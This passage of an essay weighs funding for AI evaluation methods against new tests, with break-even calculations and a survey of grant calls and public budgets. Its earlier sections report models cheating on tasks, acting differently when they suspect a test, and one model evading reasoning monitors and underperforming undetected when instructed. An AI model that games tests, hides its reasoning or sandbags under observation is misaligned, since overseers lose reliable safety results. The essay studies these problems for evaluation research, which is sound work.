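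The effect of test awareness can also change between releases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two Claude models that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. An earlier finding that models lacked this sensitivity had held for four days. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task, so its low rate on obvious tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

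### Anthropic's attempt to suppress awareness

Anthropic tried to find out how Claude Opus 4.6 would behave if it were less aware of being tested. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They subtracted one recording from the other and weakened the resulting pattern while the model worked. They tried four of these patterns and used random patterns as a control.

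Weakening one of the four patterns moderately increased bad behaviour in simulated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The rate rose above Opus 4.5's normal rate but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Weakening the other patterns had much smaller effects. In separate tests, blackmail and sabotage stayed close to zero. Accuracy on biology questions didn't change significantly, so there was no sign of sandbagging there.

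These modest effects are only partly reassuring, because the experiment did not eliminate the model's awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, but another tool for reading its internal activity still detected fairly high rates of awareness. Anthropic also notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse in ordinary conversations. If so, suppressing that suspicion makes its behaviour less like its behaviour in real use.

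Evaluation awareness has since become more common in Anthropic's audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much or in which direction awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the safety results for its effect.

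### When written reasoning becomes less useful

Testers often look for gaming in the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. Merely telling the model about a monitor could shorten its reasoning, according to a system card passage in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

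These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, and they don't establish that it hides misbehaviour unprompted. OpenAI judged it better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, Astra has also become harder to monitor, which makes the drop in flags harder to interpret.

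METR had warned of this in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR added that ordinary testing before release can't determine whether a model has done so, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

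### Whether the corrections transfer

This evidence could mean that methods also stop working when models change in kind. METR's time horizon worked from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, then produced three incompatible estimates for a model that often cheated. If so, premise 2 fails for the most capable models, whose tests matter most to release decisions. The evidence could also mean that detecting and correcting for gaming is itself a valuable method, because other measurements are unreliable without it.

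Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on transfer. They found that a procedure for choosing questions to detect awareness worked across models, but that questions chosen for one model did not reliably work on others. Earlier researchers had chosen five such questions by testing them on GPT-4.1, and then used them on every model. On some newer models, these questions underestimated awareness by up to 0.08, more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study. They still worked well for GPT-5.4, but testers could not have known that in advance. When Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose new questions for each model, the results on the remaining transcripts were better for three of the four models they checked and about the same for GPT-5.4.

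Anthropic's suppression technique fits the same pattern, since the company used the same general method on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But repeating a procedure doesn't show that its results are right, and nobody knows how either model would behave if it were truly unaware of being tested. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal of awareness stayed almost identical through the later training stages of two Olmo models. That is encouraging, but they compared each model only with other versions of itself, so the result provides little evidence about the next generation.

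Reading a model's reasoning is a procedure too, and it became less effective between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Testers can't fix this by recalibrating, because they can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The method also depends on developers' choices. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against what they write in their reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions.

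The evidence therefore supports the second reading only if somebody pays to update and recheck the corrections for each new generation of models. This conditional claim is weaker than premise 2. A stricter test would be to freeze a monitor, instruct each new model to cheat in a known set of runs, and record the share of those runs the monitor catches. If that share stayed constant over several generations, it would be good evidence that the monitor transfers to new models, at least for cheating on instruction.

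## Whether the funding conclusion follows

Premise 3 was that money spent on what lasts returns more than money spent on what expires. Even methods that transfer to newer models take time to develop, and funding them leaves less of a limited budget for tests. Two small calculations show how much good the methods would have to do to make up for the lost tests. The numbers are illustrative, because no funder seems to have published real ones.

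### A fixed budget

Suppose a funder has $10 million a year for three years and each test costs $1 million, so it can buy 30 tests. If it spends a fifth of the money on methods research, it can buy only 24. The research produces a better way of testing after a year, too late for the first 8 tests. The other 16 must make up for the 6 that the funder didn't buy, so each has to be worth 37.5 percent more than an ordinary test (8 + 16 × 1.375 = 30).

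More generally, let f be the share of the budget that goes to methods, H the number of months the funder cares about, D the number of months before the method is ready, and g the fraction by which it raises the value of each later test. The funder breaks even when (1 − f)(1 + g(1 − D/H)) = 1, which gives

g = f / ((1 − f)(1 − D/H))

A test's lifespan isn't in this formula because it cancels out. If tests last six months instead of two years, each is worth about a quarter as much, but this applies equally to the 30 tests and the 24. So with a fixed budget, premise 1 gives no reason to prefer methods.

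The horizon H matters much more. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within 18 months has little time to benefit from a method that takes a year to develop. Over 18 months the funder could buy 15 tests without the research or 12 with it. Only the last 4 of the 12 would benefit, so each of those would have to be worth 75 percent more than a test without the new method to make up for the three lost. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected grants in its first call for evaluation work to run for six months to two years. The table applies that range to a funder who spends a fifth of the budget on methods.

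| Time until the method is ready | Break-even gain, 36-month horizon | Break-even gain, 18-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 37.5% |
| 12 months | 37.5% | 75% |
| 24 months | 75% | Never breaks even |

When time is short, a funder should therefore prefer quick research, such as a better analysis of existing results, to a long study of whether scores predict real-world harm. Slow research can still make sense for a funder who is unsure how much time is left. If horizons of 18 and 36 months are equally likely, a method that takes a year breaks even at 45 percent. This is closer to the 37.5 percent for a 36-month horizon than to the 75 percent for an 18-month one, because the method can improve more tests over the longer horizon.

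Methods can also expire. If the method in the three-year example works for one year and then stops helping, only 8 tests benefit, and each must be worth 75 percent more for the method to break even. Testers may also not notice and keep using it. If the outdated method made the final year's 8 tests a quarter less valuable than ordinary ones, the break-even gain would rise to 100 percent. This worry is realistic because some prompts that helped older models made newer ones do worse.

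A method costs the same however many tests use it, so it is easier to justify when the testing budget is large. Two million dollars a year is 20 percent of a $10 million programme but only 2 percent of a $100 million one, where a gain of about 3 percent would repay it. This fixed cost is probably also the best argument for public funding, because ten organisations that each spend $10 million a year on tests could all use one published method, even if none of them would gain enough to pay for it alone.

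Few experiments indicate how large g might be. In an experiment by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, the best statistical correction for stronger models had the same effect as adding about a third more questions to a 50-question sample, but only about 5 percent more to a 200-question one. Both gains are below 37.5 percent. Better elicitation can produce a far larger gain. It nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on coding tasks, but most of that work may need repeating for the next model.

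### A duty to keep a working test

Some testers can't respond to a tight budget by buying fewer tests. A company that has promised to check every new model for a dangerous ability has to replace its test whenever the old one wears out. Suppose a replacement costs c and lasts L months, and a method that arrives after D months makes each later replacement cheaper by a fraction r. Over H months, the method saves

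rc(H − D)/L

Suppose a company is planning over 36 months, each test costs $1 million, and a method that becomes available after one year cuts that cost by a quarter. If tests last six months, the company needs four replacements in the remaining two years and saves $1 million. If they last two years, it needs one and saves $250,000. A method that costs $500,000 is worth buying in the first case but not in the second, so in this example short-lived tests do strengthen the case for funding methods.

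However, short lives also increase spending on tests. Over the 36 months, the company would spend $6 million on six-month tests or $1.5 million on two-year tests, and the method would save a sixth of that spending in either case. Short-lived tests can therefore justify spending more dollars on methods, but they don't raise the maximum share of test spending that methods could save. The conclusion that methods deserve a larger share of funding requires evidence about r, the saving per test, and premise 1 can't provide it.

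If the method expires after a year of use, the savings fall by half, to $500,000 and $125,000. If it expires whenever a test does, it helps with only one replacement and saves $250,000 however long tests last. A method's durability is therefore better measured by how many test replacements it lasts through than by how many months it lasts. This standard is hard to meet because one change in how models work can ruin both tests and methods. Reasoning models, for example, saturated several maths benchmarks and also broke the method that estimated ability from models' solutions to easy tasks.

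Upkeep reduces the savings further. If rechecking the method costs $100,000 each time the company replaces a six-month test, the saving drops from $1 million to $600,000. The savings also shrink if tests become cheaper to build. If AI tools halved the price of building a test, a method that cut the price by a quarter would save half as much as it would at the original price.

Both calculations assume that the research succeeds. If the odds of failure were even, a successful method would have to deliver twice the benefit. Both also assume that the method arrives all at once and can't improve the interpretation of old results, which probably understates its value. The fixed-budget calculation treats every test as equally valuable, which counts against methods because a sensible funder would give up the least useful tests first. If the 6 tests it gave up were worth half as much as the others,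 the break-even gain would fall from 37.5 to about 19 percent.

### Epoch AI's case for tests

The benchmarking team at Epoch AI accepts that tests become outdated quickly but still considers them a good investment. Tom Adamczewski, a benchmark developer there, expects new tests to become more expensive as AI systems take on more impressive work. He suspects that the benefits will rise with the cost, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is more powerful. He points out that if all other benchmarks were saturated, a team with the only unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks it would be reasonable to set benchmarking budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI has an interest in this conclusion because it builds benchmarks, but the reasoning is plausible.

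It is mainly a reason to spend more on evaluation as a whole, though, and rising value strengthens the case for methods. If the value of a test doubles every year, the method in the fixed-budget example improves the tests that matter most, and the break-even gain falls from 37.5 to 29 percent. The case is weaker if the most important decisions come in the first year, before the method is ready.

Burnham defends benchmarks that models have already mastered by the day of release. This defence holds for tests that show an ability exists. The first result is enough to show that, so the value of the finding doesn't depend on how long the test lasts, which weakens premise 3. The defence doesn't help a company that needs evidence of safety, and even a first result depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities.

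He proposes shortening the time it takes to build a test by building smaller ones. He argues that if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a useful task and it fails, the task could become a benchmark immediately. He suggests giving AI systems, every four months or so, a task they obviously can't do, to catch the next big jump in ability. He expects such jumps about every 18 months. More staff would also help. Adamczewski thinks three engineers could have built MirrorCode much faster than he did working mostly alone. Mathematicians can write problems for Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved maths in parallel, although Burnham reviews every problem himself.

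Small tests are good for catching large jumps but poor for comparing a model with a threshold. If a model succeeds half the time, its score has a standard error of about 16 percentage points on 10 tasks and 5 on 100. Trials with human participants, such as the one that tested whether AI helped novices in a biology laboratory, also can't be this small and still detect an effect.

Burnham's proposal includes some investment in methods, since he advises testers to "hone your methodology" while AI systems are still failing so that they can recognise a jump. A separate year-long research project would fare worse on his schedule. If the project started just after one jump and the next jump made its results obsolete, the method would be useful for only six months. In the three-year example, it would improve 4 of the 24 tests, and each of those would have to be worth 150 percent more to justify the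 project. Developing methods while running a series of quick tests looks better, because each new test is a chance to check whether the method still works.

The Epoch AI team partly disagrees about validity. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to have a much greater effect on the economy than it did. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, also seems to him to have failed as an early sign of automation. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark. Burnham replies that people expect too much of benchmarks, and that designers should choose tasks whose completion matters in itself, so that nobody has to extrapolate far.

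He would also use human judges who already do this kind of work. The judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked Google's anonymous AI solutions by the same process they used for students. This could replace some validity research where the work is harmless and somebody already assesses it. It would help much less with dangerous abilities, because testers can't let a model carry out a real attack. They have to use a substitute and justify drawing conclusions from it, so validity research is likely to be most valuable for the tests behind release decisions.

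### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's first call opened in November 2023 and closed the following July, after the funder had made $25 million in grants. It expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project. Every project had to create a benchmark for AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. The call excluded randomised trials, surveys of experts and new agent designs tested on existing benchmarks. A project that only developed methods could not have qualified. However, the call gave priority to construct validity and to scores that would rise gradually as models improved, so some of the money for tests also paid for work on methods.

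By early 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, the British and American government institutes had used benchmarks from the first call to test models before release. For example, they ran Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills for biology research, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By then Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat humans in two of five LAB-Bench categories. So within about 15 months of the call opening, official tests were using benchmarks it had funded, and those benchmarks were starting to become too easy. That supports premise 1 but counts against premise 3, because the funder got useful results before many methods projects would have finished.

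The 2025 call, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, was broader. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for three kinds of work: harder benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluation, and better access for outside testers. The scientific questions included whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones and which improvements in elicitation should trigger a new round of testing. Some of the questions came from a list of research priorities that UK AISI had published for academics. UK AISI had also run its own call, now closed, for evaluations and agent scaffolding (the kind of software that makes up a harness). The 2025 call doesn't specify how much money would go to each kind of work.

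A week before applications closed, a member of the funder's staff wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* (2025) that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, but that "low-hanging fruit" remained in evaluation science and in access for outside testers. This is the most direct evidence that the next dollar might do more good funding methods than funding tests. But it is one person's view in a post written to attract applicants, and the writer was more excited about access for outside testers than about evaluation science. The post also suggests that a shortage of good proposals was holding methods back at least as much as a shortage of money.

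One reader of the post suggested taking an old model and measuring how much its performance improved with better elicitation techniques. The results would provide much of the missing evidence about how far a score at release falls short of a model's best performance. The writer replied that they would be excited about such projects.

A critic of the call's announcement objected that tests like Cybench can't support any conclusion that matters for a decision. If that were true, funding more tests or better statistics would waste money. Open Philanthropy's writer replied that such tests are imperfect but useful proxies for dangerous abilities and already contribute to companies' safety policies, though they need to become harder and more robust before anyone relies on them. Anthropic's record supports this reply, because the company took a precaution when its tests could no longer rule out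 a dangerous ability.

### Public budgets in the United States

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing advanced models, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget stayed flat while models improved and tests became more expensive, so public funding has not increased with the rising value of tests that Adamczewski describes.

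The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million in 2026 to $28 million in 2027, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. They say the money would allow CAISI to lead American testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, including work on cyber, chemical and biological threats and on Chinese models. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows its whole AI budget rising from $56 million to $73 million. That $17 million increase equals CAISI's, so AI work outside CAISI would stay at $45 million, a small cut after inflation.

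Congress's statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science and up to $10 million to research, standards and testing at CAISI. If all of CAISI's money is counted as spending on tests and the rest as spending on methods, the share for methods would fall from about 80 percent in 2026 to 62 percent under the request. This split is rough, because CAISI's money also covers research and standards.

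This measure is poor, though. CAISI has tested models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it has also written about open questions in measurement science, and another division of NIST is setting up a secure testbed for evaluations. Some of NIST's other AI work may have nothing to do with evaluation. The request does show that the administration wants all the growth to go to the part of NIST it describes mainly in terms of testing.

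Some members of Congress want to make CAISI permanent. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would only permit this spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he had proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. At the same hearing, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the government struggles to recruit testing experts, who could earn far more in industry. Methods researchers presumably have similar options, so a larger budget for either testing or methods research might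 buy less than it seems to.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November. The government was running on a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, but its summary gives no figure for CAISI.

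NIST also organises work on methods through a consortium of outside organisations that has grown to about 280 members. One of its six groups will identify and rank the open questions in evaluation science, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, which gives no budget for the group. The consortium's output is hard to judge. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since the consortium began in 2024.

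None of these grant calls or budgets separates spending on methods from spending on tests, so they don't show what share methods receive now, and a proposal to increase that share has no starting figure. The two are also hard to separate because a team building a test often has to improve its harness and statistics. Funders could still ask each project roughly how its staff divided their time between writing tasks, running tests and developing methods, and ask a year later who had used the results. The answers would show which methods remained useful for a new generation of models, and roughly how much money or effort they saved.
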